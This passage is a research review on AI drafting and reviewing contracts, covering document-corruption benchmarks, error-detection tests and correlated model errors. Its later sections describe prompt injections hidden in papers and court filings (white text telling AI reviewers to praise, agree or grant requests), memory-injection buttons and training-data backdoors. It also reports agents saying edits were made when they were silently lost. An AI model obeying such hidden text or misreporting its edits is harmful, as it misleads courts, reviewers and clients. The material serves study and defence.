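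The models did best on the general ethics and privacy category, with an average rating of 2.01 against 3.04 for compliance and jurisdiction (lower is better). Narayanan and Singh think this is because the training text contains so much standard privacy language. Yet they also list privacy clauses among the recurring high-risk types, probably because a model can easily reproduce a commitment to protect personal data but has more trouble with the details that a particular law requires.

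A clause test also leaves out the main difficulty with a privacy policy, which is partly a statement of fact. The policy has to describe what the company collects, where the data goes and when the company deletes it. A one-line prompt contains none of this, so a model drafting from one will tend to describe what companies usually do. For example, a model might write that a small online shop deletes customer records after two years. The clause may be lawful and well drafted, but if the shop never deletes anything, it is false. A panel of judges could not find this error by reading the text, because they would have to compare the policy with the shop's systems.

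### What repeated editing does to a document

Companies probably ask a model to revise an existing document at least as often as they ask it to write a new one. Editing has a different risk because most of the text should stay as it was, and the model may change it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, Microsoft Research, 2026) measures how much of a document stays intact after editing. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 test cases that use real documents from 52 professional domains.

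Measuring damage normally requires a correct version of every edited document, which is expensive to prepare. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing each edit with its reverse. For example, a model first splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. Another session, with no memory of the first, then merges the files back in date order. If the model made no mistakes, the result matches the original ledger, so any difference is damage. The main experiment chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits.

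They also wrote separate scoring software for each domain, so that the score would depend on meaning, not wording. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower the score, while changing it to 800 grams lowers it a lot. When they tried GPT-5.4 as the judge instead, its scores correlated only moderately with the software's, at 0.47 on the harder cases, and model judges tended to overrate documents that looked right but contained serious errors. This is further reason for caution about the clause ratings, which came from model judges.

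The table gives results for the three best of the 19 models and for GPT-4o, an older model. A round trip counts as a severe error if it lowers the score by at least ten points out of 100.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a severe error within 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
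| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% |

In individual runs, the models often got through a round trip almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one, although the averages suggest a gradual decline. These severe errors account for about 80% of the total damage. Someone who checks a model's first couple of edits and finds them clean therefore learns little about the later ones. GPT-5.4 had made no severe error in 86% of runs after two edits, but in only 45% after 20.

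The kind of damage also changes as models improve. Weaker models mostly delete content, which a reader may notice because the document gets shorter. With the Claude 4.6 models, deletion explains only about a quarter of the damage, and the rest is content that is still there but wrong. In a contract, a weaker model might delete the notice clause, while a stronger one might keep it but change the agreed 60 days to 30.

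When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models the ability to read and write files and run code, all four did worse, by six points on average. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. This was partly because the models often still wrote out whole files instead of using code to change only the lines that needed it, although GPT-5.4 used code far more than GPT-4.1 did. The setup was basic, and Laban and colleagues say a better-designed system might do better.

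### Whether the results carry over to contracts

The domains that Laban and colleagues discuss by name include ledgers, recipes, subtitles, crystallography files, music notation and fiction, but none is legal. Their selection also favoured specialised file formats over ordinary office documents, which made contracts, wills and policies less likely to be included. Any implications for legal text have to be inferred from the features that made documents easier or harder to edit.

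Models did more damage to natural prose, which includes contracts, than to code or structured data, but they did less damage to repetitive documents, and contracts are often quite repetitive. Both effects were small. Document length had a much larger effect. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000 tokens, or very roughly 7,500 words. Many commercial contracts are at least that long.

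Ordinary contract edits are also easier than most of the benchmark's tasks, which rearrange the whole document. A lawyer who asks for a new payment date wants one local change, and in the tests, local changes to wording were somewhat safer than splitting, merging or sorting content. The lawyer would also normally compare the result with the previous version. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and says that production systems can reduce the damage by checking their own work and using specialised software. Microsoft sells such systems, but the point is sound. The scores show what can happen when nobody looks at the document between edits, but they don't measure how often AI corrupts contracts.

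Simulated edits may also understate the risk in some respects. In about one step in six, the models carried out only part of the instruction, and a partial edit is easier to reverse. Every instruction in the benchmark was complete and clear, whereas real users change their minds halfway through. Mixing different edits did much more harm than repeating the same one, and a contract that purchasing, legal and finance each change in their own way is closer to the mixed edits.

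### Newer models and Word files

The strongest models in the DELEGATE-52 tests date from early 2026, and developers have since released more capable ones. OpenAI's scores on this benchmark rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and most models already lose almost nothing on Python code. Today's leading models would very likely lose less than the table shows. The clause study is recent but deliberately used small models, so its results probably understate what the best current systems can do. Better models should omit fewer standard carve-outs, but they still can't write an exception that depends on something the user never mentioned, such as the fact that the supplier will handle medical records.

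AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, still had difficulty editing real office files in the second half of 2026. *The Last Mile Is the File* (September 2026) tested whether three agents could change part of an Office file and leave the rest intact. On ten easy Word tasks, Codex met the strict standard every time, Doubao nine times and WorkBuddy five times. On 50 medium tasks, not all in Word, they met it 34, 27 and 32 times respectively. None met it on any of the 50 hard tasks, though the files they delivered were technically valid.

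*DocOps* (July 2026) describes how such edits go wrong. Agents make changes that look reasonable locally, but lose track of the document as a whole or break its structure, including heading levels, tables and bookmarks. The most common failure was not checking whether the result did what the task required. Broken bookmarks matter in a contract because Word uses them for automatic cross-references. If an agent damages the bookmark behind "subject to clause 12.3", the reference can point nowhere, or to the wrong clause after the next renumbering.

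An agent can also fail to make the change at all. A Word document is a compressed bundle of files, and *WordInferBench* (2026), published in November, found agents that unpacked the bundle, edited the code inside and repacked it. If this leaves the internal references inconsistent, Word may reject the document or silently discard the edit. A lawyer who asked for a fraud exception to the liability cap could then send out a contract without it, after being told it had been added.

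## Tests of whether people and AI reviewers catch faults

A lawyer or a second AI system rereading the outgoing contract could still notice that the fraud exception is missing. Researchers measure how often reviewers catch such faults with seeded-error tests, in which they put known faults into documents and count how many a reviewer finds. Recall, the share of real faults found, means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of sound documents wrongly flagged, because a reviewer who flags everything has perfect recall.

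### Ninety real faults among 2,070 flags

Suppose 1% of 10,000 documents are faulty, and an AI reviewer has 90% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate. It flags 90 of the 100 faulty documents and 1,980 of the 9,900 sound ones. Someone must then check 2,070 documents, of which only one in 23 is faulty.

At 15 minutes a flag, checking them all takes about 520 hours, or nearly six hours for each fault found. That may still be worth paying for if a fault costs $50,000. But these figures hold only if the person checks the last flag as carefully as the first. Someone who checks twenty flags in a morning has a 41% chance of finding no real faults. After a few mornings like that, they might naturally start dismissing flags at a glance, and they would be right 96% of the time. If they dismiss half of the real faults, the whole process catches only 45% of faults, even though the software flags 90%.

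The same reviewer looks much better where faults are common.

| Share of the 10,000 documents that are faulty | Flags | Real faults among them | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,070 | 90 | 4% |
| 3% | 2,210 | 270 | 12% |
| 15% | 3,050 | 1,350 | 44% |
| 50% | 5,500 | 4,500 | 82% |

The middle rows roughly match Spellbook's figures for company filings. Carolino reports a high-risk issue in about 3% of all the contracts, but in 15% of note purchase agreements, under which investors buy a company's debt. Even if those rates are rough, the same tool could be a nuisance on routine supply contracts and quite useful on investment documents. The last row resembles a typical seeded-error test, in which about half the documents contain a fault. A vendor could truthfully report that 82% of its tool's flags were right in such a test, even though 96% would be wrong for a customer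 with few faulty contracts.

### A model that flagged almost every contract

Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, built a large test by planting errors in real US commercial contracts. They used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to introduce five kinds of error: omissions, ambiguous wording, inconsistent terms, broken structure or cross-references, and contradictory statements. Each kind came in two versions, one that made the contract conflict with itself and one that made it conflict with the law.

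The resulting benchmark, CLAUSE, has more than 7,500 altered contracts with about 24,000 changes. The contracts probably come from far fewer originals, since the method alters each one in several ways and none of the ten categories has more than 834 files. A second round of prompts filtered out weak changes. Three language-technology researchers, who were not lawyers, then checked a large sample of the changes and accepted 98.6% of it. A legal expert confirmed that the categories were realistic.

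In the simplest task, a model answered yes or no to whether a contract contained any discrepancy. On contracts from the larger of the two source collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about 92% of the altered contracts, but only about 49% of its flags were right and its overall accuracy was 48%. Those figures imply that it also flagged about 95% of the unaltered contracts. A program that always answered "yes" would have caught every altered contract, with about the same share of correct flags. At these rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash would raise nearly 9,500 flags to find 92 faults among the 10,000 documents in the example above.

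Gemini 2.0 Flash raised fewer flags, but its accuracy on the same collection was only 46% to 55%, depending on the category. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 did worse. Some flags counted as false alarms may have been correct, because the unaltered contracts were real and Spellbook found at least one issue in 60% of signed contracts. Even so, a model that could detect the added faults should have flagged the altered contracts more often than the originals.

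When the models had to find the faulty passage and explain the problem, their explanations scored about 4 out of 5 for clarity but only about 2 for completeness. Even the best model named the right law less than 14% of the time. Other models did this grading, so the exact scores are somewhat uncertain.

All four were lightweight or older models, and developers have since released several stronger generations. CLAUSE therefore provides little evidence about the best current systems. It is still useful as a warning against relying on recall figures published on their own.

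### What newer models still miss

A newer and stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, covered about 48% of the points that lawyers thought a reviewer should raise. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), published in October, describes the test. The model receives a scenario and one clause from the other side, then lists the client's risks and points to negotiate, and revises the clause. The clauses come from official Japanese model contracts, and the checklist of three to six points for each comes from the official commentary. When Claude had to draft a contract from a term sheet, it satisfied about 98% of the items checked.

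The 48% only approximates recall, because a sound objection gets no credit if the commentary doesn't mention it, and because Opus 5.5 graded all the answers, including its own. The test also has no false-alarm rate. The gap between drafting and reviewing is still large. When drafting, the model has a term sheet that specifies what to write, whereas a reviewer has to work out what to look for.

Missing text is the hardest fault to catch. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on 500 pairs of medical notes. The notes in each pair were identical except that one lacked a fact from the consultation or contained an added or altered one. AI judges read the consultation transcript and scored each note. By chance, a judge would score the flawed note lower about 50% of the time. Across eight ways of setting up the judge, the flawed note scored lower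 79–94% of the time when content was added or altered, and 50–63% of the time when it was omitted. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, these figures rose to 95–96% and 55–68%, but the gap remained.

Rewording the instructions and taking several votes did not make detection good enough to use. Detection improved when the model listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. Even so, one version caught only 25% of the notes with omissions, at a 2.7% false-alarm rate, and another caught only 37%, at 6.2%.

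*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on relying on legal AI, argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work, because nothing in the draft shows what is missing. That seems too pessimistic for boilerplate. A lawyer already knows that a liability cap usually has exceptions for fraud and breach of confidentiality, and can check for each. The argument holds better for an exception that only one deal needs, since no standard list will include it.

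Checking by list can miss omissions. Both of Fox and colleagues' methods failed when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note. In the same way, a contract's summary might mention the fraud exception while its liability clause leaves it out. A human or AI reviewer who only checks whether the exception appears somewhere would pass the contract.

### People against software, and people with it

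People also miss many faults, but they raise fewer false alarms than AI reviewers. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) inserted 4,123 errors into 973 Chinese financial documents, including contracts. GPT-4o wrote the errors and five experts checked them. Reviewers got credit for an error only if they picked out the right sentence and named the right kind of error.

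| Kind of error | Errors people found | People's flags that were right | Errors GPT-4o found | GPT-4o's flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, such as an impossible date | 61% | 83% | 79% | 39% |
| Specialist, such as a wrong legal reference | 45% | 85% | 52% | 43% |
| Reasoning, such as contradictory clauses | 44% | 85% | 57% | 28% |

GPT-4o found more errors of every kind, but most of its flags were wrong. It is an old model, and it may have had an advantage in finding errors it had written. As documents grew from about 2,500 to 50,000 words, a combined score for recall and correct flags fell from 40% to 17%.

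No published trial appears to have planted faults in contracts and compared lawyers with and without AI help. The nearest is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial on court files with real defects. If someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can rule for the creditor without a hearing, but it must first check that the papers meet legal requirements. For instance, the claim must not be too old, and a sworn statement must support the amount.

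After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 case files averaging about 55 pages, with at most ten minutes per file. Some worked alone, while others had a tool built on GPT-4.1 that recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the passages supporting it. Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent 26% less time on each requirement.

Five of the seven requirements had defects. Across those five, students working alone found about 67 of 89 defects (75%), and students with the tool found about 75 (84%). Only about a third of the rejections by students working alone were correct, compared with about half of those by students with the tool. The improvement in finding defects is uncertain because there were few defects, and for one requirement students with the tool found a slightly smaller share. The evidence that the tool reduced false alarms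 is stronger.

The students sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the tool's mistakes. They probably relied on it less because checking was easy. The tool highlighted the source passage in the original file, so a student could check a date against it in seconds.

The unaided students were also a demanding comparison. Staff at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on a case, and the court rejected none of 92 requests in the sample, although six had defects that should have led to rejection. A written checklist and more time may therefore explain much of how well both groups did.

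These results should carry over fairly well to checking a contract against a company's list of required terms. They are weaker evidence about finding a clause that nobody expected, because the students knew exactly what to look for. Lawyers also have to be willing to use the tool. *ContraVis* (2026) tested software that shows two conflicting passages of a contract side by side. All three experts thought it useful for real contract review, but only one said they would use it in their own work.

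Most other legal trials measure the work people produce, not the faults they catch. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gave law students realistic tasks with or without GPT-4 and found large gains in speed but only slight and uneven gains in quality. *AI-Powered Lawyering* repeated the exercise on six tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview and Vincent AI, a tool that draws on legal sources. Both tools significantly improved quality. Worledge and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nielsen and others in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time they took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

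### When the draft comes from a machine

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and others, doctors let through most of the errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* says that 20 primary care doctors answered 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and that four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Fox and colleagues, citing what appears to be the same experiment, report that the doctors caught a quarter to a third of the errors, and about the same share of omissions as of other errors.

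The simulation had no comparison group with drafts written by people, so it can't show whether the doctors trusted the machine too much or would have missed the same errors in a colleague's draft. The human reviewers in He et al. also missed more than half of the harder errors, and that had nothing to do with AI drafting.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes better evidence on over-reliance, from an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Rejecting a suggested clause in a contract also takes extra effort, because the reviewer has to find the related clauses and write a replacement, whereas accepting it takes one click.

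How the software presents its advice can greatly affect whether people catch its errors. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) asked people to choose the legal provision that applied to illegal online content while the AI was giving them wrong advice. One group had conventional explanations. The other had "evaluative" assistance, which generally sets out evidence for and against the options instead of arguing for one. The odds of choosing correctly were about 11 times higher with evaluative assistance, though the uncertainty is wide, from about 4 to 28 times. If 20% of people chose correctly with conventional explanations, for example, odds 11 times higher would mean about 73% did with evaluative assistance.

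People were also much less likely to recover from a near miss, where the AI recommended a provision close to the right one, than from a suggestion that was plainly out of scope. Faults in boilerplate tend to be near misses. For example, a governing-law clause that names Ireland instead of England looks normal.

Human review sometimes works very well. *For the record*, a review of research on voice software in healthcare, reports that checking by people cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those reviewers had an advantage, because a doctor who was in the room remembers what the patient said, and a misheard word often makes no sense. A lawyer who negotiated the price is in a similar position when checking the price clause, but almost nobody has such a memory of the boilerplate.

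### Guessing a hidden term

A model might do better if it first predicted what a clause should say, instead of judging whether the clause looks right. Arbel and Hoffman's study of masked terms comes closest to testing this. In one contract, a booking agreement for a rapper's European tour, they hid a clause that entitled the booking agency to its commission even if the show never took place, unless the agency's gross negligence was the cause. People read the rest of the contract and a short story in which the artist slips, gets hurt and cancels, then chose among four answers to whether the agency should be paid.

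Across three such disputes, 465 lay people were right 55% of the time and 48 lawyers and judges were right 59% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups scored well below the six models' 88% but well above the 25% expected from random guessing. The models also scored 87% on 119 other contracts that companies had recently filed with the US markets regulator, most of them too new to have been in the models' training data.

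This suggests a way to look for bad clauses. Software could hide each clause in turn, have a model predict it from the rest of the contract, and flag any clause that differs from the prediction. In the invented supply contract, where the supplier may raise prices by "no less than" inflation, a model would probably predict "no more than", so the software would flag that line for a person to read. Unlike a redline, the method needs no earlier version, so in principle it could find a fault that had been in the template from the start.

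Arbel and Hoffman did not ask the models to find a bad clause, however, and several results point to difficulties. The models were right 68% of the time even when they saw only the contract's title and the question, and accuracy fell to 60% when the contract was rewritten to favour the other side. On the 119 contracts, they were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause matched the market or legal default, but only 59.8% when it reversed the default.

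If those rates carried over to review, a model would wrongly flag about 6% of ordinary clauses, or about three in a sound contract of 50 clauses. It would also flag about 40% of the unusual clauses that the parties had deliberately agreed. A lawyer might accept that many false alarms in a contract worth millions, but not in every purchase order.

The opposite error, missing a real fault, may be more serious. A model would predict a fault that most contracts share, so the comparison would not flag it. The pari passu clause would pass, since it appears in all the recent sovereign bonds in the sample. This method therefore looks more promising for finding planted clauses than for finding faults that whole markets have copied.

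The models could also miss small details. In a dispute about surplus bottles, they answered the main question correctly in 84 runs but got the follow-up question about the price wrong in all 84. In 81 of those runs, they chose the price stated elsewhere in the contract instead of the different price set in the hidden clause. If someone had altered the hidden clause to use the ordinary contract price, the models would have noticed nothing odd.

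### Software that looks for unfair consumer terms

Faults are easier to find in consumer terms because the law describes some of the bad clauses in advance. In 2018, European researchers introduced CLAUDETTE, an early attempt to find these clauses automatically. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) describes CLAUDETTE as using machine learning and a set of legal categories to detect potentially unfair clauses in online terms of service. Researchers have since extended the approach to several languages.

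CLAUDETTE's categories are still used as a test. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026), published in November, gives a model written rules based on them and on the EU directive on unfair terms, and the model must sort each clause into one of three groups. The first covers unfair terms about the service and liability, such as a right for the company to change the terms on its own. The second covers unfair terms about procedure and consent, such as treating someone as bound merely because they visited the site. All other clauses count as compliant.

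The best kind of software for the task depends on how much training data is available. *Text to Trust* (2025) compared three approaches on the CLAUDETTE data. Older, smaller language models fully trained on labelled clauses gave the strongest overall results. Lighter training of larger models needed somewhat fewer resources for the accuracy it gave. GPT-4o and o3-mini, which received only instructions, were quick to set up and had high recall but did worse overall, presumably because they raised more false alarms, the same weakness that CLAUSE exposed.

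False alarms may be less of a burden here than in business contracts because one-sided clauses are common in online terms, so a larger share of flags should be right. But software that judges one clause at a time can miss the context, and whether a term is unfair under EU law often depends on the rest of the contract. For example, "We may raise the price on 30 days' notice" looks like an unfair right to change the terms, but the next sentence may let the customer cancel free of charge.

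The categories also cover only clauses that are present, not omissions such as failing to mention a customer's right to a refund. Furth-Matzkin's experiments suggest that such omissions cost people money too. Because the categories describe well-known abuses, a planted clause of a new kind could fall outside all eight.

### When the checker resembles the drafter

An AI reviewer is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the text. Arbel and Hoffman's 119 contracts allow a rough estimate of how often this would happen. Each model was wrong about 12.6% of the time, and the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.54. If two models each have error rate p and their errors have correlation r, the chance that the second is wrong on a contract the first got wrong is p + r(1 − p). Here that is 0.126 + 0.54 × 0.874, or about 60%, compared with 12.6% if the errors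 were independent.

A second model would therefore get the right answer on only about 40% of the contracts that the first got wrong, although it is right on 87% of contracts overall. It could catch a few more errors if the two models gave different wrong answers, since the disagreement would be a warning. But the models tended to give the same wrong answer. All six got the same five contracts wrong, each with a clause that reversed a market or legal default, and on two of those contracts all six gave the same wrong answer.

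The pattern is even stronger on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. Flagging every disagreement would catch nearly all the errors but would again produce many false alarms.

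An AI checker from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the model that drafted the document. In one comparison in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and one from Writer, a company with no publicly stated link to Google, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* puts the usual correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3, far below the correlation between the errors of the three models it tested.

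This evidence concerns answers to questions and doesn't measure how well a model reviews its own contracts. CLAUSE offers slight evidence the other way, since Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the faults and was also the best of the four models at locating them, ahead of the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. But it had been instructed to write bad clauses. An accidental fault is usually text that the model rated as likely when drafting, and the same model will probably rate it as likely again when checking.

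People's errors may overlap less with a model's errors than a second model's would. In the trial on court files, students with the AI tool were more accurate than the tool alone on six of the seven requirements, and more accurate than unaided students on all seven. The margins over the tool were only one to three percentage points and not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that a person adds something a second model would not.

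## How a clause could be planted on purpose

The researchers who planted faults in those tests had nothing to gain if a fault escaped notice. Someone who plants a clause for profit will choose the place, wording and moment that make discovery least likely. One of the best-documented examples, from more than forty years ago, involved a typewriter.

### The release that John Hand retyped

The facts were undisputed in *Hand v. Dayton-Hudson*, a 1985 ruling by the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. John Hand, a lawyer, had worked for the retail company Dayton-Hudson since 1967 and lost his job in February 1982. The company offered him $38,000 if he signed a release giving up any claims against it. He refused, saying his employment contract already entitled him to that sum. The company drafted the release anyway and gave him until 20 March to decide. On 19 March he said he was ready to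 sign, and he brought the document to a meeting with a company official named Harms.

The document was Hand's own version, which released every claim "except as to claims of age discrimination and breach of contract". He had used the same model of typewriter, copied the headings, paragraphs and punctuation exactly, and attached the outline of his benefits as in the original. Both sides signed. In December 1983 Hand sued the company for age discrimination and breach of contract.

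The change went unnoticed because Harms thought the company had written the document. Michigan law normally holds people to contracts they sign without reading, but the court made an exception because Hand's trick had caused the failure to read. His silence about the change was fraud, even without an outright lie. The court rewrote the release to match the company's original, which ended both of Hand's claims. Michigan courts usually rewrite a contract only when both sides have made the same mistake, but they can also do so when one side is mistaken and the other has committed fraud. One of the three judges doubted that the law allowed this remedy, but accepted the result because Hand had never offered to return the $38,000.

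It helped the company that it still had its original text and that Hand had admitted in a sworn statement that he prepared the new release deliberately, to "turn the tables". If a chatbot had drafted the release that afternoon, no earlier version existed, and Hand blamed the chatbot for the exception, the company would have needed clear and convincing evidence that he knew the text did not reflect what the company intended. Language models make a planted clause only slightly easier to write than a typewriter did, but they could make it much harder to prove that anyone planted it.

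### Who has access and who could notice

| Who plants the clause | What they would gain | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The other side in a negotiation | Better terms than the two sides agreed | The opposing lawyer, before signing |
| The owner of a template | The same advantage in every contract made from it | Anyone who reads a copy closely, though no redline marks the clause |
| The company selling the drafting tool | Business for itself or for a partner that pays it | Its own staff, or someone who compares drafts from rival tools |
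| Someone who tampers with training data or reference documents | An advantage over users they may never meet | The model's developer, or whoever looks after the reference documents |
| Nobody, because the model itself favours one party | Nothing, though one party benefits | Someone who asks for the same draft on behalf of each side |

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a planted clause in a contract, will or policy to an AI system. This is only weak evidence that none exist, because most boilerplate goes years without being invoked and few documents record which words a model wrote.

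### Text that only machines read

In Hand's case, a negotiating party planted a clause in a real document. If the other side uses AI to review contracts, the same party might also try to mislead the AI. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a law firm's client alert by Bush and Gray, explains why this is possible. A language model receives the user's request and the document as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them, so it may treat a sentence in the document as an instruction. A human reader won't see that sentence if it is in white type on a white page.

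Researchers have already hidden instructions to AI reviewers in scientific papers. In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported such instructions in 17 papers whose lead authors came from 14 institutions, according to the passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers on the preprint server arXiv and none on four others. He calls this a minimum, since authors can remove the instructions before posting.

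One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the text as a trap for lazy reviewers who let AI do their work. Lin finds that hard to believe, because a trap could have used a neutral instruction, but all 18 papers contained requests for praise.

The evidence on whether such text works is mixed. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of these lines and could not show that it helped, because the model rated the paper very highly even without it. Lin's test found no effect when the user had asked for criticism. But controlled studies reviewed in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) found that hidden instructions can raise ratings.

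Hidden instructions appeared in legal documents within a year. *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (Lee and Wood, 2026) recalls that Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, raised the possibility of hidden instructions in court filings as a thought exercise in November 2025. In May 2026 a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers R$84,000 (about $16,500) for hidden text in a petition. The text instructed any AI to contest the petition only superficially and leave the supporting documents unchallenged. In a separate case, Brazil's Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, a regional labour court, found white text at the end of an appeal, asking for every request to be granted. The court imposed a fine and ordered disciplinary and criminal inquiries.

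That summer, Matthew Elliott was suing a medical group in Connecticut without a lawyer. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, he hid instructions in a motion, in tiny white type, telling any AI to agree with him. Someone at the court noticed odd gaps on the page. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, reports that the text affected no ruling because the court doesn't use AI to review filings. The judge still withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically. When 404 Media uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and requested a decision, ChatGPT ruled against it. When asked, ChatGPT said it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it.

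The first Brazilian case comes closest to a negotiation. Bush and Gray say the target was Galileu, an AI tool that helps judges draft decisions, which detected and blocked the text. *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), by the São Paulo law firm Elias, Matias Advogados, describes the instruction as an attempt to make any AI tool in the case prepare a weak defence. That reading fits the instruction's wording better, since contesting a petition is the defendant's job. But the defendant never appeared, so the case can't show whether the trick would have worked on an opponent's software.

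Text hidden in a contract could stop an AI reviewer from reporting a clause planted elsewhere in it. Bush and Gray say that commentators see this as the greater danger, because a business rival isn't bound by lawyers' professional rules. So far people have only argued that this could happen. Hidden text also seems fairly rare where people have counted it. A study of 196,682 résumés, which Search Engine Journal dates to May 2026, found some in about 1%. Bush and Gray add that more than 90% of the insertions were invented skills and experience, which leaves at most about 200 that gave the software instructions.

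Visible wording might also mislead an AI reviewer. *A Judge Found Hidden Instructions for AI in a Court Filing* (2026), an essay by the Polish law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec, argues that respectable-sounding filler could make a model judge a one-sided clause too leniently. The essay says no controlled experiment has tested this on contracts. Its best indirect evidence is a small study of 100 Indian Supreme Court decisions, in which a legally irrelevant cue changed one model's verdict 37% of the time.

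### Template owners and tool sellers

The owner of a template can plant a clause in it without using AI. This has very probably happened in sovereign bonds, where scholars found changes favouring governments and consider most of them deliberate. AI adds a new kind of template, the standing instructions a company gives its drafting tool. If a landlord tells the tool to leave out tenants' rights to repairs, every lease it drafts will omit them.

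The seller of a drafting tool is in a different position, because it isn't a party to the contracts and its customers expect it to be neutral. Suppose a tool drafts 100,000 supply contracts a year, and an arbitration centre pays the seller to be named in the disputes clause. If 1% of the contracts end in arbitration and the centre charges $5,000 a case, the clause brings the centre $5 million. If each case costs the customer $1,000 more than it would at a rival centre, the expected loss is only $10 per contract, so no customer has a reason to investigate. The risk for the seller is that many customers could notice the same name in their contracts and start asking questions.

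This route is so far only hypothetical in legal drafting, but the commercial motive is real. Search Engine Journal reports that in February 2026 Microsoft found 31 companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons to get themselves into the memory of AI assistants. Those companies did not make the assistants, and their instructions were not about contract terms. A maker has far more direct access to its own assistant than they had.

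### Tampered training data and reference documents

Someone could also change what a model learns. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a particular cue appears. They found that the number of bad documents an attacker needs stayed nearly constant across training sets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would mean about 43 times as many bad documents for the largest set as for the smallest. A bigger training set therefore gives less protection than people had thought.

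The study did not involve legal text, and its biggest model had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), far fewer than leading systems are thought to have. An attacker planting a contract clause this way would also have to guess which model the victim will use, perhaps a year ahead, and write wording that would be useful in a deal nobody has negotiated yet. Experiments have shown that tampering can work on models in general, but its use against contracts is still theoretical.

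Reference documents are an easier target, because anyone who can edit one file in a drafting tool's trusted collection may influence every draft that uses it. The attacker could be an employee or a contractor, and would know exactly who uses the collection. *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026), from Brazil's National Council of Justice, warns courts about this risk and recommends controls against tampering with the databases that judicial AI systems consult. It also warns that a summary can look impartial even after a hidden instruction has distorted it. The note gives no example of a tampered database.

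The same thing can happen without tampering. A company that grants a supplier an unusual concession may store the signed contract in its collection. The tool could later retrieve that clause as a company precedent and include it in draft contracts for other suppliers, even though nobody chose to reuse it.

### A model that favours one side without being asked

A model can bias a document even if nobody wants it to. The best direct measurement of this is the lease advice experiment in *Artificial Incompetence?*, in which GPT-4 Turbo scored 30 standard clauses from 0 to 100 by how strongly it would recommend renegotiating each one. The clauses were deliberately neutral and identical for every client, so any difference in scores between clients had to come from the model.

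| Client | Average difference from the score for an individual | Largest difference in the client's favour | Largest difference in the individual's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small company | 3.98 points | 39.28 | 5.82 |
| Large company | 2.99 points | 22.68 | 8.42 |
| Nonprofit | 3.71 points | 29.43 | 5.36 |

The model gave everyone about the same advice on most clauses. The averages depend on a few clauses where it urged organisations much more strongly than individuals to renegotiate. The experiment used one lease and one model that is now old, and did not test for statistical significance, so the averages may not be reliable. Clients would find the pattern hard to notice because each sees only their own advice.

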